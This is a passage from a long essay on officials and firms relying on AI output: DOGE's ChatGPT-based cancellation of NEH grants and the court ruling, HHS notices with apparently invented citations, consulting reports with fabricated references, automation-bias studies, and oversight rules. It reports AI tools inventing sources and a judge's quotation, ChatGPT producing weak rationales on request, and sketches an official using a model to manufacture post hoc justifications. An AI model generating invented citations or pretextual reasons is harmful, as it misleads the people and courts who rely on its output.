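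McMahon suspects that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to label grants as DEI. That is possible, but nobody tested it, and the wording of the question may be enough to explain many of the errors, since almost any project about people has some relation to diversity if the standard is "at all". The procedure also made it more likely that grants would be wrongly listed than wrongly left out. DOGE's final list combined the grants that staff had flagged with those that ChatGPT had flagged, so ChatGPT could add grants to the list but not remove any that staff had flagged.

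### What the chair noticed and the grantees read

Fox put ChatGPT's explanations into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale" and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chair. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had been involved, but he saw that some of the rationales made no sense. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that where a rationale made clear that a project had no DEI component, "there is no justification for canceling the project's funding".

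In several experiments described earlier, explanations did not help people spot wrong answers. The explanations at NEH were so poor that reading them was enough to spot the errors. But McDonald's email also acknowledged that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. This was still blind automation, because McDonald could recognize the errors but had no power to stop them.

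Fox sent most of the termination notices on 2 April, from an email address outside the agency. DOGE had drafted them and typed McDonald's name at the bottom. The version McMahon reproduces doesn't mention DEI. It gives several other reasons, including that the grant no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities", that it "materially fails to comply" with its terms, and that NEH was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda.

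The claim about compliance had no basis because nobody had checked whether individual grantees were following the terms of their grants. A historian who received the letter could have spent days searching her accounts for a breach that no official had found.

It isn't clear that ChatGPT's answers played much part in the cancellations. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists for cancellation and spared about 40. By McMahon's count, 1,057 were cancelled because of a perceived link to DEI. Of the roughly 460 grants without the DEI label, about 420, or nine in ten, were cancelled anyway. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate".

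Even so, McMahon concluded that the 1,057 grants were cancelled "on that basis and that basis alone". Cavanaugh's testimony partly supports this, because he agreed that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. The label was enough to end a grant, but grants without it were often cancelled too. ChatGPT may therefore have supplied a reason for many cancellations that would have happened anyway.

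### The ruling of 7 May 2026

McMahon found the mass termination unlawful on three grounds. The first was that it violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. The government can choose its own message, but NEH grants support the speech of private scholars and institutions, and officials can't withdraw that support because they dislike the viewpoint.

The second ground was equal protection. According to *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process* (2026), a summary by the law firm LCW, the court found that the review expressly relied on characteristics such as race, religion and sex. In their *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) and other plaintiffs quote rationales that amounted to little more than "Black lawyer" or "woman writer".

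The third ground was that DOGE had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. Congress gave authority over NEH grants to the agency's chair, not to DOGE. McMahon called McDonald's name on the letters "a fig leaf".

None of the three grounds depends on ChatGPT's mistakes. Fox testified that ChatGPT had correctly flagged a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust, because the film concerned "marginalized female voices". Cancelling that grant was just as unlawful as cancelling the plastics history. Testing ChatGPT against experts' judgements on 100 grants might have shown Fox how often it was wrong and spared some projects, but cancelling grants on a forbidden criterion would still have been illegal even if ChatGPT had applied it perfectly.

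The government argued that it had lawfully carried out presidential directives and reduced spending, and that it did not have to subsidize every form of protected speech. It said that McDonald had made the final decisions. It also argued that the dispute belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles claims for money under government contracts.

### "The devil made me do it"

According to McMahon, the government also suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. In the milder passage she quotes from its brief, the government instead made ChatGPT's role sound too small to matter, arguing that Fox had used it only to bring out the context of the grant descriptions and "inform DEI rationale".

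McMahon answered both. She compared the first to the excuse used by one of the comedian Flip Wilson's characters, a woman who blamed the devil for her misbehaviour. "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument," she wrote. DOGE had selected the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She added that lawyers whose briefs contain citations invented by AI could offer the same excuse, but most accept their punishment.

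The claim that ChatGPT had only a minor role failed for lack of evidence. Fox called its answers an "intermediary step", which implies that a person considered them before deciding. McMahon found "not a scintilla of evidence" that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed whether the rationales made sense. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant he had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT.

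Someone with an excellent tool may seldom have reason to override it, so a lack of overrides doesn't always mean a lack of review. But the answers here included answers about the plastics history, a museum's exhibition on whaling and an edition of ancient Roman laws, and anyone who had read them with an open mind would have rejected some.

The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) suggests that the remark about the devil could set a precedent for other AI cases. Other courts don't have to follow McMahon, a trial judge, though they may find her reasoning persuasive. The facts were also unusually simple, because the same people wrote the question and acted on the answers. An agency that buys a scoring system could argue that it neither wrote nor knew the criterion. McMahon's point about adopting the answers would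 still apply to that agency, but her point about choosing the criterion might not.

LCW reports that the court declared the terminations void and ordered the government to rescind the notices. The government also had to send every affected grantee written notice of the ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge ruled DOGE grant cuts violated First and Fifth Amendments*. ACLS (2026) announced that it was continuing a separate appeal over the closure of NEH offices and programmes, not the cancelled grants, with a hearing set for 29 May.

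### Seven references in a health department's notices

The second case concerns the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, which Congress funds through the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). By law, three quarters of the grant money must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective. The rest is for developing and testing new ones.

On 23 June 2026, HHS invited grant applications under new conditions. Grantees would have to include abstinence education and promote "body literacy", which the department defined as the ability to understand how a healthy body functions. Three days later, it cancelled nearly all the existing grants. Two counties and two non-profits sued.

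The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), issued on 19 August, found that HHS's notices cited studies that "appear either not to exist or not to support" the claims attached to them. The evidence was the plaintiffs' declaration, which reported that five of seven cited articles could not be found as cited. Two of the five seemed to be completely made up, and the other three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals. HHS did not rebut this evidence.

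The court called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" but did not find that AI wrote these seven. The HHS opinion identifies no tool, prompt or author, whereas the judge in the NEH case had the prompt, the answers and testimony from the person who typed the question. Techdirt's headline, *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies*, overstates the ruling because the court gave no order about AI.

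AI is still a likely explanation. A careless person can easily copy the wrong journal title from someone else's bibliography, which might account for three of the references, but people seldom invent whole articles by accident. HealthDay (2026) notes that an earlier report on children's health, led by the same department, also cited several studies that did not exist. HHS did not respond to *The Washington Post*'s request for comment. The department published the references, whether a person or AI wrote them, and a staff member could have looked up the seven titles in an hour. Private firms have made the same mistake in reports for clients.

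The references were only a small part of why HHS lost. The court concluded that the policy was probably "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for agency decisions that are unreasonable or inadequately explained. HHS had banned content that "normalizes" teenage sexual activity without defining the term. It had required abstinence education despite evidence, which it did not rebut, that teaching only abstinence is generally ineffective. It had also departed from its own earlier policy without explaining why.

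Real references would not have saved the body literacy requirement either. The department's notice acknowledged a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide", and the plaintiffs presented evidence that no existing pregnancy prevention programme centred on the idea. Most of the money was for repeating proven programmes, but there was no such body literacy programme to repeat. Seven real articles about health education would have made the notice look better, but only an evaluation of an actual programme could have filled that gap.

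Cooper (2026), in *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, barred HHS from implementing the new policy until a final ruling. The order covers the new conditions in the June notices but does not restore the cancelled grants, which had supported more than 50 programmes, according to Langreo (2026), in *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program*. The grants were worth about $67 million, according to Common Dreams. The judge left them cancelled because it was uncertain whether his court or the Court of Federal Claims had the power to reinstate them.

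### Reasons that come too late

American courts judge an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time. The rule goes back to *SEC v. Chenery*, a 1943 Supreme Court decision. The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought while the company was being reorganized. The commission believed that earlier court decisions required this. The Supreme Court held that they did not, and refused to uphold the order on other grounds the commission raised during the case.

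The rule keeps a lawyer from defending a decision in court with a better argument than the agency had. It also leaves the choice of policy with the agency, because a court that supplied its own justification would be making the decision itself. But an agency that loses may try again. The commission reconsidered the matter, issued the same order with new reasons, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947.

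In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the agency gave its reason on time, but the reason was not genuine. The Secretary of Commerce wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census and said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question long before the Justice Department requested it, and that his own staff had prompted the request. The Supreme Court called the explanation contrived and sent the matter back.

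In the HHS case, the court applied the rule against late reasons. At the hearing, the government's lawyer said that not all programming would have to address abstinence or body literacy. The court thought such qualifications might be sensible, but wrote that "they were proposed by counsel, not the agency". The notices required both topics, so the court refused to consider the lawyer's softer version. The court did not apply the rule to the doubtful references, and had no reason to, because they had been in the notices from the first day. The plaintiffs exposed those references by looking them up.

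McMahon did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs such reviews, so the NEH judgment does not rest on the rule. But the rule was important earlier in the case. The government had first given her 27 documents as its complete record, and they did not show who had selected the grants or how. In December 2025 she ruled that a court can't judge an agency on its actual reasons without the material behind them, and she ordered a fuller search.

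The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including the first evidence that DOGE had used ChatGPT. McMahon relied on the demand for "genuine justifications" in *Department of Commerce* to explain why her order was necessary. Without the order, the grantees might have had little to challenge except a form letter that mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT.

### When plausible reasons are cheap

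The rule in *Chenery* works best when producing reasons takes effort. An official who has to write four pages before cancelling a grant may discover while writing that the case is weak. Suppose instead that she decides on Monday to cancel a grant because she dislikes its subject. That evening, she has a language model write four pages about weaknesses in the project's methods, and on Tuesday she signs the cancellation. The pages are a post hoc rationalization, but the decision legally dates from Tuesday, when the reasons were already in the file.

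A court that checks only the dates would miss this, but the rule would still hold the agency to what it had published. HHS's lawyer could not withdraw the agency's strict conditions, and HHS would have been equally bound by them if a model had drafted them and nobody had read them closely. An agency that publishes unread text takes on commitments it doesn't know about, so its lawyers have good reason to insist on reading it.

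Courts can also compare the stated reason with evidence that is harder to manufacture. They can check whether a cited study exists, and whether any record supports a letter alleging that a grantee broke the rules. They can also compare decisions with one another, since reasons written one at a time may each sound fine and still conflict. McDonald, for instance, could not explain why DOGE had kept a grant for encyclopedia entries on Virginia's Revolutionary era while cancelling others that related to inclusiveness.

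The prompt may be the most useful evidence, because it records what the official wanted. Fox testified that he used ChatGPT "to highlight why" a grant may relate to DEI, which is different from asking whether it did. An investigator can also rerun the prompt. If the model answers "Yes" for 90 of 100 projects that experts consider unrelated to DEI, that answer is almost worthless as evidence. The investigator could also ask whether the same projects relate "at all" to patriotism or economic growth, and would probably get many arguments for keeping them.

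The agencies' reasons failed partly because officials were careless. The NEH spreadsheet had hashtags, and the HHS notices cited articles that anyone could search for. A more careful official could give a capable model the agency's past decisions, tell it to cite only real studies, and delete the conversation afterwards. *Department of Commerce* would then be of limited help, because judges inquire into an official's real motives only after a strong showing of bad faith. They also can't reject a sound reason merely because the agency had another, undisclosed one.

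A model can find real weaknesses in almost any project, including the ones the official likes, so a true criticism of one grant doesn't explain why the official cancelled it and kept another. Weak methods might justify ending a grant, whoever noticed them and when. But if the official never discloses the actual reason, the grantee can't contest it and voters can't judge it.

When reasons are easy to produce, an agency can also more easily try again after losing, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did. The HHS notices were already a second attempt. In October 2025, another judge had struck down similar guidance, partly because it "entirely lacked" a reasoned explanation. The department took until the following June to issue new documents, which still explained very little. With a current language model, it could produce a long, well-referenced explanation for a third attempt within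 days. A court would then have to assess each argument, which takes far longer than noticing that an explanation is missing.

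## Consulting reports with invented references, and why review missed them

A manager, a partner and often the client's own staff read a consulting report before it is published, yet some reports contain invented references like those in the US health department's notices. In 2025 and 2026, outsiders found false references in reports by Deloitte, KPMG and PwC, three of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting networks. EY, the fourth, had the same problem. Its Canadian firm recalled a 2025 report in May 2026, according to AB magazine.

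| Report | False content | Who found it | Firm's response | Repaid or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, for Australia's government, July 2025 | Invented books and articles, and an invented quotation from a judge | A welfare law researcher | Said AI tools had probably contributed | Partial refund, corrected report |
| Deloitte, for Newfoundland and Labrador, May 2025 | At least four invented articles | A local news site | Said AI had supported a few citations | Corrected report, compensation undecided in March 2026 |
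| KPMG, October 2025 | Altered references and untrue case studies | GPTZero, a maker of AI detection tools | Said it was reviewing what had happened | Withdrawn in June 2026 |
| PwC Middle East, four reports, 2024 to 2026 | Four invented references and many unsupported claims | GPTZero | Said it was updating some citations | Corrections only |

### An invented quotation from a judge

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, under which jobseekers who miss their obligations can lose welfare payments. The 237-page report cost A$440,000. Newsday (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found its errors and alerted the media.

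The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI*, a set of letters and emails, shows what Rudge's discovery led to. The consulting report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists, although she had written blog posts with similar titles. It also gave an article by Terry Carney the wrong title and used it to support a point about modular software design.

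A second release, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI*, contains the most embarrassing error. Deloitte quoted a judge in *Amato*, a 2019 case about automated welfare debts, as saying that officials can't lawfully reduce a person's entitlements based on an assumption without evidence. The judge's order contains neither that statement nor the two paragraphs Deloitte cited.

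The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte later told Australia's finance department that it had also used AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. A language model asked to complete a citation may well make up a page number, because page numbers are as arbitrary as the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues discuss.

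Deloitte also acknowledged that it hadn't followed its own policy on telling clients about AI. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the fee. Paoli (2025) reports that Deloitte agreed to a partial refund.

The corrected report disclosed the use of AI, but Deloitte's letter listing the changes mentions only the code analysis that the department had approved. A reader of that disclosure could easily blame the errors on the approved tool, although Deloitte had traced them to a different use of AI.

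Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings. That may be true, since much of the review rested on interviews, documents and computer code. But a finding that doesn't change when its references turn out not to exist was never based on them. The department's check of the references has a column headed "Deloitte reference", with real works listed opposite some of the invented ones. It lists a real article by Carolyn Adams about the structure of the information commissioner's office opposite an invented article attributed to her about personal responsibility in social security. Writing a claim first and then looking for a source to cite is post hoc rationalization, even when the source is real.

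### Research that its supposed authors never did

Deloitte's 526-page staffing plan for the health service of Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province, cost about C$1.6 million. *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*, published in November 2025 by the local news site The Independent, identified at least four citations in the plan to articles that apparently don't exist.

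One citation supported the claim that paying staff to stay costs less than recruiting and training new ones. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor named as an author, said that her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis or had the financial data for one. The error therefore affected a claim about how the province should spend money. Another citation supported the claim that respiratory therapists had more work and stress during the pandemic. A reviewer would be unlikely to look up that citation, because the claim sounds obviously true.

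In The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, the firm stood by its recommendations and said that AI had not written the report but had been "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". The provincial health department later defended the plan, telling Ricochet that its long-term value lay in a forecasting model and that the false citations had not affected that model. The distinction is fair, but it is not evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

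The client had few means of control. The Canadian Press' *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026) found that the 2023 contract did not mention AI. A resident complained to the province's accounting regulator, which decided in May 2026 that it had no jurisdiction. It supervises only Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm, but Deloitte Inc., a consulting company, had written the plan. Someone who saw "Deloitte" on the cover could easily have assumed that a professional regulator oversaw the work.

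### Real sources that don't support the claims

KPMG's report was about companies' use of AI agents. In GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, investigators traced its 45 references and found that only five were accurate. Another 28 pointed to real sources but with altered titles, authors or other details, and 12 were too vague to trace. The investigators also judged whether each traceable source supported the claim attached to it. Sorting those judgements by the accuracy of the reference gives an unexpected result:

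| Reference | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

The accurate references were no better as evidence than the altered ones, though five is a very small sample. A reviewer who confirmed that each source existed would still have missed most of the false claims. For instance, KPMG said a Japanese railway used AI agents to recommend journeys and predict disruptions, but the best match for the source it cited is a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI.

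PwC's reports show the same problem more clearly. A later instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found only four references across four reports that met GPTZero's definition of an AI invention, but the reports' claims were much worse. One report put the number of public charging points for electric cars in China at 13 million, whereas the cited source gave 3.58 million. Another stated that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using a PwC framework called "Citizen Pulse" to improve services. GPTZero found no public evidence of this, although PwC had apparently run surveys under that name in Australia.

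GPTZero sells the software it used and promotes it in its articles, so it benefits from finding many errors. GPTZero says the software catches 99 of 100 flawed references but also flags any it can't verify online. If 10 of 1,000 references were invented and the software wrongly flagged 5% of the other 990, it would flag about 60, of which only 10 would be invented. A person therefore has to look up each flagged reference to find out how many are invented.

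The *Financial Times* verified errors in both firms' reports. The strongest evidence against KPMG came from the organizations it had described. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London called KPMG's claims about them untrue or misleading.

GPTZero's statements about who or what wrote the text are less certain. Its detector gave an 84% chance that AI had written all of the "Citizen Pulse" report, but readers cannot check that figure. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* notes that the extent of AI's involvement in the KPMG report remains unconfirmed. The one piece of direct evidence for PwC is a web address in a footnote that still carried a ChatGPT tag. It shows that someone got a link from ChatGPT, which is a reasonable way to find a source if they then read it.

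KPMG said it expects staff to verify their sources, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. PwC told the *Financial Times* that it expects its people to follow its quality control processes, according to TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations*. Both statements describe rules, and neither firm has published a record of who checked which reference.

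### Why these cases don't give an error rate

The Next Web's *PwC sells advice on using AI responsibly* (2026) estimates that the Big Four have published hundreds of papers on AI. Investigators exposed a handful with invented references, but they had looked for suspicious papers, and nobody has checked a random sample. Firms also write many reports for private clients that outsiders never see. The true share of reports with invented references could be far lower or far higher than the exposed cases suggest.

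The rate of invented references is easier to estimate in academic publishing. GPTZero examined more than 4,000 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and Fortune (2026) reports that at least 53, or roughly 1%, contained invented citations. Three or more reviewers had read each of those papers. This rate doesn't show how good the reviewers were at catching invented citations, because it excludes papers they rejected or had the authors correct. They could have caught none of the affected papers, if about 1% had invented citations to begin with, or nine in ten, if about 10% did.

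### How two reviewers can be no better than one

If two reviewers each catch half of the errors in a report and work independently, the second catches half of what the first missed, and 25% of the errors get through. If both miss the same errors, 50% get through. The same happens if the second reviewer trusts the first and signs without checking.

Most real cases fall somewhere between these. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of the errors, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

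*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

If *m* is one half and the correlation is 0.5, 37.5% of errors get past both reviewers. The formula assumes that each reviewer's care is fixed, but people may check less carefully when they know a colleague will also check. If each then catches only 25% of errors instead of 50%, about 56% get past both even when they work independently, compared with 50% for a single careful reviewer.

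Reviewers often miss the same errors because they use the same method. The Australian emails include a clear example. On 1 July 2025, three days before Deloitte delivered the final version, a department staff member sent the firm twelve corrections, nine to broken web links and three to page numbers. Whoever made the list had read the footnotes closely enough to notice a stray space in a web address. But the references to Crawford's supposed books had no links, so a check for broken links could not catch them.

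If a report has five broken links and five invented books, a reviewer who checks references only by clicking every link will catch half of the errors. More reviewers doing the same will catch the same half, yet the client and the firm can both truthfully say that several people checked the references. The emails are evidence from one case and don't show what Deloitte's own reviewers did, but reviewers in any organization will miss the same errors if they all look for the same thing.

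### Accountable for what?

In experiments, the effect of accountability has depended on what people must answer for. Having Deloitte's name on the cover and its fee at risk would therefore not necessarily have made people careful.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and automation bias*. Students did a simulated flight task in which they tracked a target and watched several gauges, with help from an automated aid that was usually right. The aid sometimes failed to report a problem or recommended an action that the gauges contradicted. The researchers told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance, and others that they would have to justify the accuracy of their decisions, their response times or how well they tracked the target. The rest did not have to justify anything.

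Students held accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Accountability for speed or tracking did not have the same benefit. A manager who holds a team accountable for meeting a deadline may therefore not reduce its errors.

Professionals may respond less to such instructions. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator and found that telling them they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but that correlation may only mean that conscientious people both feel responsible and check things.

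These experiments are more than 25 years old and used gauges rather than prose, but they fit the Australian emails. In the last week of the project, the client and the firm discussed the delivery date, formatting and the removal of the word "DRAFT", all things that somebody was sure to notice if they went wrong.

### A second pair of eyes

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues also compared people working alone with two-person crews, in *Automation bias and errors: are crews better than individuals?* (2000). Crews were just as likely as individuals to follow the automation's wrong instructions and to miss events it failed to report. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second. A follow-up with professional aircrews, *Aircrews and automation bias* (2001), also found that a second pilot didn't remove the bias, but in that study the training had no effect.

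In these crews, two people worked side by side with the same aid. Consulting reports usually pass from one reviewer to the next, which is closer to the experiment in *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023). In it, 42 people searched images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the others received boards that a robot had apparently already inspected, with the defects it had found marked. The robot was reliable at first, then missed five defects near the end.

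People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Yet the second group spent about as much time on the boards and looked at about as much of them. The researchers suspect that this group looked without paying full attention. If that is right, a time sheet or a record of opened pages wouldn't reveal the difference. With only about 20 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain.

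The experiments on crews and robots give good reason to doubt that an extra reviewer halves the remaining errors. They don't show that second reviewers are useless, and none tested partners reviewing a junior consultant's report. A partner may be more suspicious of a trainee than these participants were of a machine, but could become less so if the trainee's draft is as polished as the partner's own writing.

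### Haste, workload and rare errors

The evidence on whether people rely more on AI when hurried is mixed. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2024) had 28 experts estimate how much of a tissue sample consisted of tumour cells. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements for wrong AI advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) found that a deadline changed how people used AI help with logic puzzles, and that the change depended partly on how prone each person was to overreliance.

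An older experiment supports the common view about workload. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated system. They missed many failures of a system that had been consistently reliable when they also had other tasks to do, but caught failures well when monitoring was their only task. A partner who reviews a report between two client calls resembles the people who had other tasks.

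*The Effect of Cognitive Load and Task Complexity on Automation Bias in Electronic Prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2018) complicates this with a later analysis of the prescribing experiment, in which the medical students reported how much mental effort the task had taken. Students who missed dangerous medicines reported less effort than those who did not, although the researchers had expected overloaded students to miss more of them. The students may have failed because they didn't try hard enough rather than because they had too much to do. If so, giving reviewers more time will help only when they use it to check.

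In the visual search research described earlier, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, and each layer of review makes errors rarer for the next. If 2 references in 100 are false and the first reviewer removes half of them, the second has only 1 in 100 to find. The second reviewer may therefore catch a smaller share than if they had reviewed the report first. This is an inference from search tasks, and nobody seems to have measured the effect in reports that several people review.

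### When the target is to agree with the tool

The litigation over nH Predict concerns an alleged target that, unlike a deadline, would not leave people free to disagree with an AI. UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, has used this tool to predict how long patients will need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued in federal court in Minnesota (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). They allege that the insurer used the tool's predictions to override doctors and end payment too early, and that it disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions.

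That month, STAT's *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (Ross and Herman, 2023) reported that managers had set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the algorithm's prediction. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across many patients, an employee could lengthen one person's stay only by shortening another's. Either way, a reviewer would have had little room to correct a mistake. UnitedHealth says that the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

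In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled on the insurer's request to dismiss the case. He dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed claims for breach of contract and bad faith to continue. No court had yet found the allegations true. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

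*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee, found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The finding does not establish why refusals increased, and other changes at the company could have contributed.

The lawsuit's best-known figure, an alleged 90% error rate for the tool, needs the most caution. The families base it on the denials that patients appealed, about nine in ten of which were reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, so 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. These figures don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. Patients with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, so the appealed denials are a poor guide to the rest, just as the exposed consulting reports are a poor guide to the unexposed ones.

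Such a target, if it existed, would also have made the tool look accurate. When employees end payment on the day the tool predicts, many patients leave that day, so the prediction matches the records. A new version trained on those records would learn to predict the same short stays. This argument describes how such a target would work, and the litigation may or may not show that it happened.

### When nobody learns how a decision turned out

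A patient who goes home too early may fall or return to hospital, but the employee who approved the date won't necessarily hear about it. Consultants are even less likely to hear about an invented reference, because it causes no visible failure. The errors in the Canadian plan became known only because a reporter asked the supposed authors whether they had written the articles.

Suppose a firm publishes 500 reports, 50 of which contain an invented reference, and outsiders expose one. If the firm judged by complaints, it would estimate its error rate at 0.2%, when the true rate is 10%. In Lijo's earlier example, checking saved time only if the tool erred in more than about 0.85% of cases. If checking and fixing errors took the same time here, staff who relied on the complaint rate would reasonably stop checking, even though the true rate would justify continuing. Each month without complaints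 would then seem to confirm their decision.

This account of trust growing uncorrected resembles Kasneci and Kasneci's "calibration debt". It is plausible, but it rests mostly on argument, since nobody has followed an office for several years to see whether its checking declines. Short experiments support parts of it. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that people who had seen an aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than people who had only heard that it could fail. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that brief practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets after the feedback stopped. But feedback doesn't always work, as with the physicians who struggled to learn from their patients' results.

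Even when an error comes to light, other offices may not learn from it. The Australian department confronted Deloitte about the invented references in August 2025. The Canadian plan, which Deloitte had delivered by May, stayed online with its false citations until The Independent wrote about them in November. The two Deloitte firms are legally separate, and nothing public shows whether anyone in Canada rechecked old reports in those three months.

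Meanwhile, the false claims can spread. GPTZero found that ChatGPT and Gemini cited KPMG's report in their answers, and trade publications had already repeated some of its figures. A consultant who doubts one of those figures and asks a chatbot about it may now get confirmation based on the original mistake.

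## Rules and routines meant to make organizations check

An organization that rarely hears about its errors has to look for them. Since 2011, US bank supervisors have asked banks to look for errors in the models they use for lending and other business. The European Union has passed a law that will require people to oversee certain AI systems and know about automation bias. As of December 2026, neither set of rules requires anyone to check what a chatbot writes.

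### What US bank supervisors ask for

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance called SR 11-7. They asked banks to have each model validated by people who had not developed it, and to subject models to "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, and the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same text.

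The new version keeps "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to stay objective, and have the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". DOGE's staff overruled the acting chair of the humanities endowment, who lacked that influence.

The guidance has become weaker in other respects. It says that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure", which gives a bank more room to validate a model within the department that built it. According to Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy, the 2011 text set no size threshold, whereas the new one mainly addresses banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors also promise not to criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they may still act if poor model management leads to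 unsafe practices or breaks the law.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a neural network that predicts whether a borrower will default, but not a language model that drafts the loan officer's memo about that borrower. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of generative AI and AI agents.

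On 4 November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examiners who evaluate the use of AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence" following a recent executive order. In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that controls could get stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple the technology. A basic rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

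The OCC's supervisory framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an output before anyone uses it, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can step in. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that a human on the loop needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. The law firm also notes that the framework sets no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks.

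The OCC used AI to prepare the framework and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. An examiner who received the same one-sentence assurance from a bank about its credit memos would not know what the reviewer had checked or how many errors the reviewer had found.

Banks may face such questions even without a binding rule. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state supervisors published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

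### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems. A provider develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The provider must build some safeguards into the product and may identify others for the deployer to carry out.

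The passage on automation bias, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to supply the system so that its overseers can understand its capacities and limitations and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The overseers must also be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

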